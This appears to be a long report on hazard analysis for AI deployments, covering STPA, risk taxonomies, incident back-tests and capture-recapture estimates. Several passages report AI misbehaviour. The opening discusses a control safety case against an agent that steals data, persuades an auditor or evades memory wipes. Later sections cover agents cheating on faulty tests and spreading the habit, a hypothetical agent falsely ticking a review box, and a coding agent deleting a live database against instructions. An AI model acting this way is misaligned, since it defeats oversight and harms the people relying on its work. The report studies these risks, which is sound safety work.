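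The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It writes code, runs experiments, reads and changes files, and uses the web. The company doesn't know whether the agent is trustworthy, so it adds safeguards. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check the agent's work for signs of sabotage or theft, and a human auditor inspects suspicious cases. Software wipes the agent's memory between tasks, and a security team can shut down the deployment. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this arrangement. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

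Mylius listed six losses and focused on the loss of the company's secret research. He assumed that the company already had a threat model with 18 hazards, and he followed one of them, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then drew the control structure, checked the commands against the four types of unsafe control action, and chose four unsafe actions to explain in detail.

In one of the resulting scenarios, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company is rushing to finish important research. The security staff wrongly believe that closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to enforce a shutdown if the research managers resist. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to accept work the auditor would otherwise have rejected, and nobody checks the auditor's decision. In the third, a software bug makes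 the memory wipe fail without anyone noticing, and in the fourth, the agent keeps information between tasks in some other way.

Mylius concludes that the analysis made explicit several causes that the safety case should address, while acknowledging that Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive. The delayed shutdown is the most useful example. The monitoring works and the problem doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, so tests of the model alone wouldn't reveal it. The clinic could have the same problem if its director left automatic sending on after a serious error because 400 patients were waiting for refills.

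The paper is a demonstration and doesn't measure how complete STPA is. It follows one of 18 hazards, in a published design rather than a real company's system, and leaves out everything that happens before deployment. Because the 18 hazards came from the assumed threat model, a hazard missing from that model could also be missing from the STPA. Nobody applied another method to the same design with similar effort, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

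Mylius also answers the objection that STPA is too slow and expensive for companies in a race, citing a Google pilot. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is a judgement made in hindsight, but the cost is small for a large company. Mylius recommends a trial in which one or two people analyse a real system, compare their findings with the company's existing hazard list and record the cost. Such a trial would provide much better evidence than the demonstration.

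A tool that uses a language model to write hazard lists is also an AI deployment. When Tetteh and colleagues ran STPA on such tools, they found hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports emailed with errors unresolved, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. At the clinic, the vendor's documents similarly steered the analysis, without any tampering, because they didn't mention the "approve all" button.

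### Starting from a taxonomy of AI risks

An analyst can instead start from a taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of risk AI can pose, and consider how each could arise in the system being analysed. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework does this by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a chain of events that damages a reactor core.

As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the taxonomy has four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do), and the areas of society it could affect. The assessor considers how an AI system could cause harm by being bad at something and by being good at it. The assessor then traces paths to harm forward from the system's features to their effects and back from possible harms to their causes. Because there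 is little failure data, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and writes down the assumptions behind them.

For the refill assistant, the prompt about competence reveals a hazard that arises when the assistant works well. If it renews blood-pressure tablets quickly and correctly, patients have fewer reasons to see a doctor, who might have noticed another health problem. The category for effects on society reveals a different hazard, which is that if a thousand clinics use the same model, one error about a drug could affect patients at all of them in the same week. The analyses of a single clinic above missed both hazards because nothing in the control structure or the information flows suggested them.

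A taxonomy also helps before anyone knows how a model will be used, when there is no deployment to diagram. It might even have helped expose the nurses' habit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that US government guidance on generative AI lists interaction between people and AI as a source of risk. That heading would give an analyst a reason to check how the nurses actually use the queue, though someone would still have to observe them to find out.

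The main danger is that a long list of headings looks complete. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that taxonomies take a long time to develop and may seem complete when there is little data behind them. Taxonomies also reflect what their writers worry about. For example, according to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks focus more on what models can do, such as helping to make biological weapons, than on how people deploy them. Adding past incidents helps only partly, because many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which are more likely to cover events that attract public attention.

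Structural methods are better than taxonomies at finding hazards specific enough for someone to fix. Unlike "inaccurate medical advice", which is a category that doesn't identify a cause, "the assistant sends a renewal before the doctor has saved the new dose" shows the vendor what to change. The two approaches work well together, since STPA starts from a list of losses and hazards, which a taxonomy can supply. If a small clinic had time for only one, it would probably get more from drawing its own control structure, because a taxonomy doesn't show who does what in that clinic.

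### Cheating that spreads between agents

A good hazard list can become wrong when the deployment grows. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or violate its instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

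In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat (34%) still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

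The agents that cheated in teams used the same model as agents that had mostly behaved well alone. An FMEA row based on single-agent tests would therefore have been about right for one agent but wrong by a factor of 13 for a team whose record contained an accepted cheat. Wisakanto and colleagues had warned in 2025 that several AI systems together can behave in ways that are hard to predict from studying each alone. A taxonomy could therefore have included a general category for such behavior, but not this mechanism or its strength.

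Suppose the clinic adds agents for test reminders and insurance forms that share a log with the refill assistant. The software won't accept a renewal unless someone has ticked "latest test reviewed". One agent ticks the box for a patient who has had no test, and the log shows that the software accepted the renewal. The refill assistant might then start to do the same. Nobody knows whether it would, because Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Changing models could also introduce or remove this hazard, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

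A calendar date is therefore a poor trigger for reviewing the list. The clinic should also redo the analysis when the vendor changes the model, the assistant gains a new tool, or another agent becomes able to read its output. If the clinic has kept its control structure diagram, the change appears there as a new arrow, and the analyst can start from that arrow.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any others that appear in data collected after the system goes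 on the market. The provider must continue this work, with regular updates, for as long as the system is in use.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A refill assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

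Pressing "approve all" without reading the drafts is arguably misuse, because the vendor's instructions tell nurses to read each one. The vendor would have trouble arguing that this was unforeseeable, since researchers have warned for years that people stop reading frequent confirmations. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and removing the button would be a design change. The renewal that goes out before the doctor has saved the new dose is a harder case. It arises from the system's intended use, but a vendor that had never watched doctors write their notes could plausibly say that it was not foreseeable.

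Article 9 doesn't specify a method or how complete the list of risks must be. The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models have a similar gap. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for developers of these models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that California's SB 53 also leaves the methods largely open. Technical standards are supposed to give providers of high-risk systems more detailed guidance, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for amending the Act.

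## Testing language models against AI incidents that happened

Nobody can check the analyses of the refill assistant against what later went wrong, because the clinic is imaginary. Real deployments leave records of their failures, and researchers have started to score language models against those records. Shebl tested the two hospital teams' lists in the same way and found that they contained 59% of the reported incidents. Testing a language model this way is harder, because its training data may include reports of the incidents.

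### One AI system and its project files

In December 2025, two researchers at the Advanced Institute of Industrial Technology in Tokyo published a test based on CrossConnect, an AI system that a Japanese television broadcaster had used to pair up 28 people to exchange ideas about cooperation between cities and rural regions. One program picked out skills and interests from the participants' profiles, an optimisation algorithm chose 70 pairings over five rounds, and a language model wrote a reason for each pairing. One developer ran the system from a home office and sent the broadcaster the results in a spreadsheet.

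The researchers gave 23 language models the same description of the system and asked each model three times for 25 incident scenarios, which produced 1,725 scenarios. One expert, with experience in system development and legal compliance, compared them with the project's incident reports and emails. A scenario was a hit if it matched something that had gone wrong, and the hit rate is the number of hits divided by 25. The expert also marked scenarios as unusable if they contradicted the description, were too vague to act on, or were ordinary IT risks.

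| Model | Hit rate | Usable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo (best) | 58.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 88.0% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 37.3% | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| o4-mini (worst) | 9.3% | 49.3% |

These models are now well behind the best available ones, so the ranking doesn't help anyone choose a model today. The sixfold range is more interesting, because every model had the same instructions. The researchers also found that a model's fluency was unrelated to its hit rate, so a manager couldn't identify the better lists by how professional they sounded.

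The hit rate is closer to precision than recall, because it is the share of a model's scenarios that match an incident, not the share of incidents the model found. If the project had ten incidents, a model that used 15 of its 25 scenarios to describe one of them would score 60%, more than any model in the test, while missing the other nine. A model that described all ten once and added 15 other scenarios would score 40%. The researchers don't report how many incidents the project had or which ones most models missed. They could probably calculate each model's recall from their existing ratings by noting which incident each hit matched.

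The researchers also matched predictions to incidents fairly loosely. In one documented incident, a bug left some participants with few partners or none. The researchers credit the two best models with pinpointing a real bug in the matching algorithm, but Gemini 2.5 Flash described a bug that paired people with very different skills, and Llama 4 Maverick Turbo described one that produced unexpected results. A developer wouldn't know what to test from Llama's description. If they followed Gemini's, they would compare partners' skills and could easily miss that someone had no partner.

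Some of the exclusions are hard to defend. The expert rejected a scenario in which an intruder breaks into the developer's home Wi-Fi and steals the participants' personal data, saying it had nothing to do with the AI. Yet the researchers praise Llama 4 Maverick Turbo for a scenario in which malware infects the developer's home computer. Both events belong in an analysis of the deployment, which includes the place where the developer works. The expert rated a tenth of the scenarios again three months later and almost always gave the same rating, but a second expert might have judged them differently.

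The researchers also classified how each model approached the task, using reasoning logs for eight models and the scenarios themselves for the other 15. Models that began by breaking the system down into people, data flows and technologies had an average hit rate of 47%. Those that began with general risk headings averaged 38%, and those that brainstormed first and then fitted the ideas to the system averaged 22%. This fits the advice to draw a control structure before looking for hazards. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers mostly inferred the approach from the same scenarios they were scoring, which they acknowledge could make the argument circular. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick were both in the first group but scored 25 points apart. Their hit rates had a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs, so chance may explain part of that gap.

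A major strength of the test is that its incidents came from a small project's private files, so the models almost certainly had not read about them.

### Deciding whether a category of risk applies

Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM (2026) built a much larger test from public incidents. Their paper, *LITMUS*, describes a tool that checks whether a given category of risk applies to a given use of AI. The categories are the 24 in MIT's AI Risk Repository, such as "false or misleading information" and "overreliance and unsafe use".

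LITMUS first combines a risk and a use into a claim, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in voice commands for cars. A language model splits this claim into smaller claims about parts of the use. LITMUS then searches the web for text about each smaller claim and calculates how probable the claim is given that text. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, LITMUS reports that the risk applies.

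The researchers took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. A language model rewrote each incident as a short description of what the AI was for, leaving out what went wrong. For these descriptions, the right answer was always that the recorded risk applied. Since no database records risks that don't apply, ChatGPT invented five harmless uses for each category, 120 in all. The researchers ran the same test on GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI has published for anyone to run. They worded every claim in two ways, that the risk is associated with the use and that it is not.

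In the table, F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as in the HAZOP test, and the figures follow from the counts.

| | Wording of the claim | Incident risks caught | Incident risks missed | Harmless pairs flagged | Harmless pairs cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Is a risk | 199 | 1 | 32 | 88 | 0.92 |
| LITMUS | Is a risk | 196 | 4 | 33 | 87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Is not a risk | 200 | 0 | 55 | 65 | 0.88 |
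| LITMUS | Is not a risk | 177 | 23 | 11 | 109 | 0.91 |
| Always answer yes | Either | 200 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0.77 |

The last row is a rule that flags every risk for every use. It has perfect recall without any knowledge of AI, and its F1 is 0.77 because 200 of the 320 correct answers are yes. GPT-OSS-120B does much better than this rule, but when the researchers negated the claim, the model reached perfect recall while flagging 46% of the harmless pairs. Part of its recall therefore comes from a tendency to answer yes.

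Negating the claim cut LITMUS's false alarms from 33 to 11 but raised its missed risks from 4 to 23. These changes cancel out in the F1, which is 0.91 for both wordings. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude from the equal F1 scores that LITMUS is not sensitive to the wording, but the counts don't support that. The difference would matter to a company, because a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas a missed risk may get no safeguard.

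The mix of cases also makes both systems look better than they are. Suppose only four of the 24 categories apply to a deployment. At the rates for the positive wording, either system would wrongly flag five or six of the other 20, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

### Recognising a hazard and thinking of one

The test supplies the category, so GPT-OSS-120B only has to answer yes or no about a risk that someone else has named. Its recall of 99.5% therefore doesn't prove that it can find nearly all the hazards of an AI system. The difficulty at the clinic was that nobody thought to ask about the "approve all" button. The car-safety test by Wu and colleagues has the same limit, because it supplied the malfunction.

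A category is also much broader than a failure mode. If asked whether overreliance was a risk for the refill assistant, almost any model would correctly answer yes, but that answer would leave out the button and the nurses' lack of time. "Overreliance" could equally refer to a patient who stops seeing a doctor, which needs a different remedy.

A back-test's result can depend on how broad the categories are, even when the list of risks stays the same. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the same 24 categories that LITMUS uses, half of the incidents were of a type the company had disclosed neither before nor after the event. That share fell to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% when any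 mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure.

Even at the finest of these levels, a match can mean very little, because in nearly half of the valid matches the filing contained only a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A company could therefore cover every future incident by writing one vague sentence for each of the 24 categories. Filings exist to warn investors, so these figures don't show how well the companies' engineers know their own hazards.

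Coverage also varied widely by kind of harm, which the overall percentage does not show. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and the company's filings mentioned no risk of that type. A language model's list of hazards could also miss nearly all harms of one kind and still have a respectable average.

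Another problem with the LITMUS test is that a language model wrote each description after reading about the incident. One incident involved self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights in San Francisco. The rewritten description is of a vehicle meant to "detect and respond to traffic signals", although a self-driving car also has to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. The description doesn't mention the failure, but it singles out the task the car failed at, which someone describing the car before the incident would have had no reason to do.

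Rewriting an incident can also change which system it describes. One example that taught the model to rewrite incidents starts from a study of thousands of malfunctions and 144 deaths in robotic surgery. The rewritten version describes a database tool for monitoring complications, which has quite different hazards from a surgical robot.

The harmless pairs also have weaknesses. In one, a system decides who can have credit from records of money flows alone, and the answer key says unfair discrimination is not a risk. But people's earnings and spending can be related to their sex or ethnicity, so a model could reasonably flag this pair, and the test would count that as a false alarm. The published harmless examples also contain limiting phrases such as "only when", "exclusively" and "a fixed dictionary", while the incident descriptions are full of broad aims, so a model could separate many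 of the pairs by style without considering the risk.

To test whether models can think of hazards, researchers would have to give them a system description written before launch, provide no categories, and ask for a list of hazards. The CrossConnect study asked for such a list, but the researchers wrote their description after the system's incidents, when they could know which details had mattered.

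### Zillow and the treatment of missing evidence

One risk that LITMUS missed comes from the American property company Zillow, which closed Offers, its division for buying and reselling homes, after its price predictions proved inaccurate. The rewritten description mentions only a model that forecasts house prices to help people make decisions. When LITMUS searched for evidence that such a model might lack capability or robustness, it found articles about highly accurate price predictions and classified the risk as not applicable.

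A published success is poor evidence that the next model will work, because a model that predicted last year's prices well may still fail when the market turns. The description also left out the most important fact about the deployment, that Zillow was buying houses. A forecast that is 5% too high does little damage on a web page, but it can wipe out the profit on a house the company has just bought.

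LITMUS found at least some evidence about house prices. The scoring rule is more worrying for a hazard that nobody has written about. The tool can find that the evidence supports a small claim, contradicts it, or is too thin to settle it, but the final verdict counts only the support. Suppose a claim splits into four small claims, and the search finds support for two and nothing either way for the others. The rule requires support for more than half, so the verdict is that the risk does not apply, even though the tool found no evidence against it.

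This rule penalises new hazards most. Tirupathi and colleagues report that the category for risks from several AI agents working together received many negative verdicts because the literature is sparse, even where the risk was real. Vaid published the experiments on cheating that spreads between agents only in November 2026. A search a year earlier would have found much less about this kind of cheating, and the resulting verdict could have reassured a company.

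Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that LITMUS can't give a complete list of risks. They advise users to treat unsettled cases as gaps in the evidence and to have experts consider emerging hazards separately. This is good advice, but building it into the tool would be safer. LITMUS already calculates all three outcomes, so it could report "no evidence found".

The test couldn't have exposed the problem, because all 200 incidents had already happened and been reported. The paper doesn't mention a date limit on the web search, so the tool may sometimes have found articles about the incident it was supposed to anticipate.

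The search does have the clear benefit of letting a reviewer open the sources. When the researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only 14 were correct in every detail. But a genuine source may still be irrelevant. In one example, LITMUS flags toxic content as a risk for software that manages a fleet of vehicles, because text collected from websites to train AI often contains abuse. Three experts judging the relevance of such evidence agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

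### What incident databases leave out

Tests like this one usually use the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a snapshot of 1,405 incidents drawn from 6,787 reports and treats harm estimates based on it as lower bounds. Incidents reach such databases mainly through the press. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that relying on press coverage leaves out unreported incidents and gives too much weight to large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in that study. A back-test therefore can't measure whether a model finds hazards whose harm nobody reported.

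*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds that the voluntary databases often lack the details people would need to learn from an incident. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had passed laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. Reports under the EU's law will go to the authorities, not the public, so outside researchers may not be able to test models against them.

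Near misses would provide many more test cases than accidents, because they are more common. American aviation collects them through a voluntary reporting system run by NASA. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard, partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting to it. A similar system for AI could record cases where a nurse caught a bad draft, and analysts could then check whether their list of failure modes included the error.

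Even a well-documented incident is hard to classify. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers read the same reports of ten incidents and separately rated the severity of each kind of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also had to discuss their differences before settling on a single category for each incident. The figures are rough because there were only ten incidents, but any test that assigns one correct category to each incident has the same problem, since a model could name another risk that contributed and get no credit for it.

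The incidents in the database also have to involve the kind of system being tested. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert-ranked list of security risks with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, did not involve a weakness in a language model. They included facial recognition errors and discriminatory hiring tools. Counting these as misses would have made the experts' list look far worse than it was.

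Despite these faults, an incident record can reveal that a set of tests omits a whole class of hazards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents. Of these, 92 describe failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The paper compares the registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test in InjecAgent involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database against instructions.

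News reports can also be wrong about an incident's cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) checked this by rebuilding each reported incident offline, along with a copy that lacked only the supposed cause, and running agents on both. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the supposed cause present and in at most 1% without it. Of the 72 incidents that had done real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task required but overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also serving the live website.

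The same experiments suggest that entries in a hazard list should be specific. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, while a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard did not prevent most of the harm.

Lists of risks written by people have also matched incident databases poorly. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the documents that developers publish with their models, and compared them with researchers' lists and 869 incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical limits and bias, and researchers about governance and effects on society. Neither group paid much attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. Fraud is newsworthy, so the database may exaggerate the gap. Still, language models learn from documents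 like these and could easily overlook the same risks.

### Testing only on later incidents

A language model has probably read many of the public reports that such databases collect. One description in the LITMUS study is of a chatbot that learns from its conversations with users and adapts its replies. The researchers removed the chatbot's name, but a model that has read about Microsoft's Tay, which began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, could easily recognize it. The model might then answer correctly because it remembers the incident rather than because it can foresee new ones.

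*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) requires that a model be tested only on incidents that happened after it was trained. *OracleProto* (2026) also builds its forecasting test around models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends, and hides later information from them.

To apply the rule to hazard lists, a tester could give a model with a known cutoff only the documents that existed before the system's launch, block any search results from after the cutoff, and store the finished list with its date. Engineers would then compare the list with incidents that begin after that date.

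Allmendinger and colleagues could find the date when the harm began for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the rest, they used the date in the database. If a database lists an incident in August but the news had covered it since March, a model with a June cutoff could have read about it.

The main drawback is the wait for enough incidents to accumulate, by which time the company may have replaced the model twice. Most single deployments also have few serious incidents, so a study would have to pool results from many deployments. Researchers could get an answer sooner from private incident logs like CrossConnect's, because a model can't have learned about an incident that nobody published, but companies would have to be willing to share their logs.

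A model may still recognise a new incident because it resembles an old one. This is a fair way to find hazards, since Taylor recommended that human teams study past accidents for the same reason.

One tool has already been tested on later data, though for the narrower task of recommending past incidents relevant to a new AI product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, trained the tool on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on products from the next 20 months. A language model judge preferred its recommendations to a generic baseline's in 85.3% of comparisons, almost the same as the 86.2% for the earlier products. The tool evidently keeps working on products it was not trained on.

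However, the judge rated how relevant the incidents seemed, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether the products went on to have similar failures, which they could do by following the products for a few years. The original version of the tool compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the technology and the industry. The 21 people who tried it raised considerations that these features missed, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, so the researchers added 13 more.

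### Hazards that have not yet caused an incident

Testing against later incidents solves the problem of memory, but it can't show whether a list contains hazards that haven't yet caused harm. Suppose a fault in the refill assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a death. The chance that it causes none in three years is 0.98³, or about 94%, so a back-test after three years would probably give the same score to a list that includes the fault and one that omits it. This limitation matters most for the worst accidents, which are often the rarest. Estimates based on the overlap between independent lists don't need incidents, but they have other difficulties.

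A model's hit rate even falls when it lists such hazards. Phi-4 Reasoning's scenarios for CrossConnect were nearly all usable, but only 37.3% were hits. Another 60% were plausible events that had not happened to 28 people in five rounds of meetings. A model that filled its list with everyday software bugs would have scored better than one that used some of its 25 entries for a rare but serious leak of personal data. A company that used the hit rate to choose or train a model could end up with one that predicts routine problems well but leaves out the worst ones.

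## Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. When two teams have searched for hazards separately, engineers can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many hazards both teams missed before any incidents occur.

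### The estimate from two lists

Suppose one team finds *a* real hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* hazards are on both lists. The second team then found *m* of the first team's *a* hazards, a share of *m*/*a*. If it was just as likely to find a hazard that the first team had missed as one that the first team had found, it should have found about the same share of all the hazards. With N as the unknown total, this means that *b*/N = *m*/*a*, so

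N = *ab*/*m*

Together, the two lists contain *a* + *b* − *m* different hazards. Subtracting these from N leaves (*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*)/*m* hazards that both teams missed. This is the number that only the first team found, multiplied by the number that only the second team found, divided by the number that both found.

The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reported an 80% overlap between its paired HAZOP teams and said each team missed 5% of the other's major scenarios. If each team had listed 100 major scenarios, these figures would give the following estimates.

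| What the figure means | Shared | Different scenarios found | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team missed 5% of the other's list | 95 | 105 | 105.3 | 0.3 |
| Overlap is 80% of each team's list | 80 | 120 | 125 | 5 |
| Overlap is 80% of the combined list | 89 | 111 | 112.5 | 1.4 |

The same phrase, "80% overlap", can therefore mean that five scenarios escaped both teams or that one or two did.

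The two hospital teams in Shebl's study each listed 50 failures and shared 17, which gives an estimated total of about 147. Their lists contained 83 different failures, so about 64 would be missing from both. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from roughly 100 to 185. The estimate also depends on who matches the entries. If a stricter reader accepted only 12 of the 17 matches, it would rise to 208. False entries also raise the estimate, because a failure that can't happen will usually be on only one list.

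### When the teams miss the same things

The formula assumes that the second team's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the first team found it. Suppose that both HAZOP teams studied only normal running, and that a fifth of the plant's major scenarios happen during startup. The teams still list 100 scenarios each and share 95, so the estimate is still 105.3. But that estimate covers only the four-fifths of scenarios that happen in normal running, and the plant's total is about 132. Both teams have therefore missed about 27 scenarios, not the 0.3 that the formula implies, and no one could tell this from the two lists.

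A fifth isn't an extreme assumption if Process Improvement Institute is right that most major accidents happen outside normal running.

The estimate is also too low when some hazards are harder to find than others. For example, a plant might have 100 obvious hazards, each with a 90% chance of being found by a given team, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 20% chance. Two teams working separately would each find about 110 hazards, with about 85 in common. The formula would then estimate a total of 142 hazards, with about seven missed by both teams, when they had actually missed about 65, nearly all of them obscure. The overlap is large because both teams found most of the obvious hazards, so it is a poor measure of how well they searched for the rest.

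Teams with different specialities produce the opposite error. If a team of electricians and a team of chemists each find mainly the hazards in their own field, their lists will share few entries and the estimate will be too high. This may have happened at the hospital, where the two teams had different mixes of professions. But both teams also failed to list omitted doses, which would make the estimate too low. The lists alone don't show which error was larger.

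### Tests on software documents

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more thoroughly than safety engineers have. In 1992, Eick and colleagues introduced it to software inspection, in which several people read a design or program to find defects. The inspectors searched separately before they met. Eick and colleagues didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is a weak check, because inspectors who have all overlooked the same defect will find a low estimate plausible.

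A better test uses documents whose defects are already known. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight versions of requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and NASA satellite software. Each had 15 to 29 known defects and was read by six to eight NASA professionals working separately. The researchers then formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the known number of defects.

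The estimates were generally too low. The researchers' standard was a typical error of at most 20% with no wild estimates, and no version of the method met it with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the most suitable version was typically 27% too low. Another was closer on average but unreliable. The worst estimate from any version was 15 times the true number.

The versions that worked best with four or five inspectors allow for some defects being harder to find than others. One of these, the jackknife, uses the number of defects that only one inspector found, since many such defects suggest that others remain. In its simplest form, it multiplies this number by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the number of different defects found. In the imaginary plant with 200 hazards, the two teams found 135 different hazards, 50 of them by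 only one team, so the jackknife gives 135 + 25 = 160. This is better than 142 but still 40 too low. An earlier report on the same inspections, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, gives typical errors of 5% to 16% for versions that allow for harder defects, with at least four inspectors.

Even these results may make the method look better than it is. The researchers counted only defects that the developers had already noticed, including some found in later stages of the work, so the "true" number left out any defect that nobody noticed. They also had no false alarms to sort out, and two people merged the inspectors' lists so that one defect described in two ways would not count twice. A company with a new hazard list would have to remove false alarms and merge duplicates without a list of known hazards to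 check against.

Other studies mostly agree. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, were more optimistic about small groups. In their simulations, a version that allows for inspectors of different ability worked well with only two people when its assumptions held, but the real inspections suggest that they often don't. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, and that the field needed more experience using the method in practice.

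For hazard lists, the estimate of how many hazards are missing is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. If the estimate from two teams' lists is 30, the search should probably continue, provided that the entries are real and correctly matched. The company learns much less from an estimate of zero.

### Repeated runs of one language model

Few companies would pay for four separate HAZOPs of one plant, but running a language model four times costs very little. An engineer might therefore run a model ten times, treat each run as a separate inspection, and stop when further runs add no new hazards.

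Tetteh and colleagues had several models analyse the STPA tool they had built, with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same 128 unsafe control actions in each of three runs. For any two of those runs, capture-recapture estimates a total of 128 × 128 / 128 = 128, so nothing appears to be missing. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248 for the same system. Some of the extra 120 may be wrong, or may divide the same hazards more finely, but the agreement between Gemini's runs is not evidence either way.

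More randomness would make the runs differ without making them independent. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies Good-Turing coverage to repeated answers from a language model. The formula is 1 − *f*/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers and *f* is the number that appeared only once. Suppose ten runs on the refill assistant from the earlier example produce 20 hazards each, for a total of 200 entries. If only two hazards appear in just one run, coverage is 1 − 2/200, or 99%.

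This means the next entry from the same model has about a 1% chance of being new, but the list may still be missing more than 1% of the clinic's hazards. If the description leaves out the "approve all" button, all ten runs will probably leave it out too, and coverage will still be 99%.

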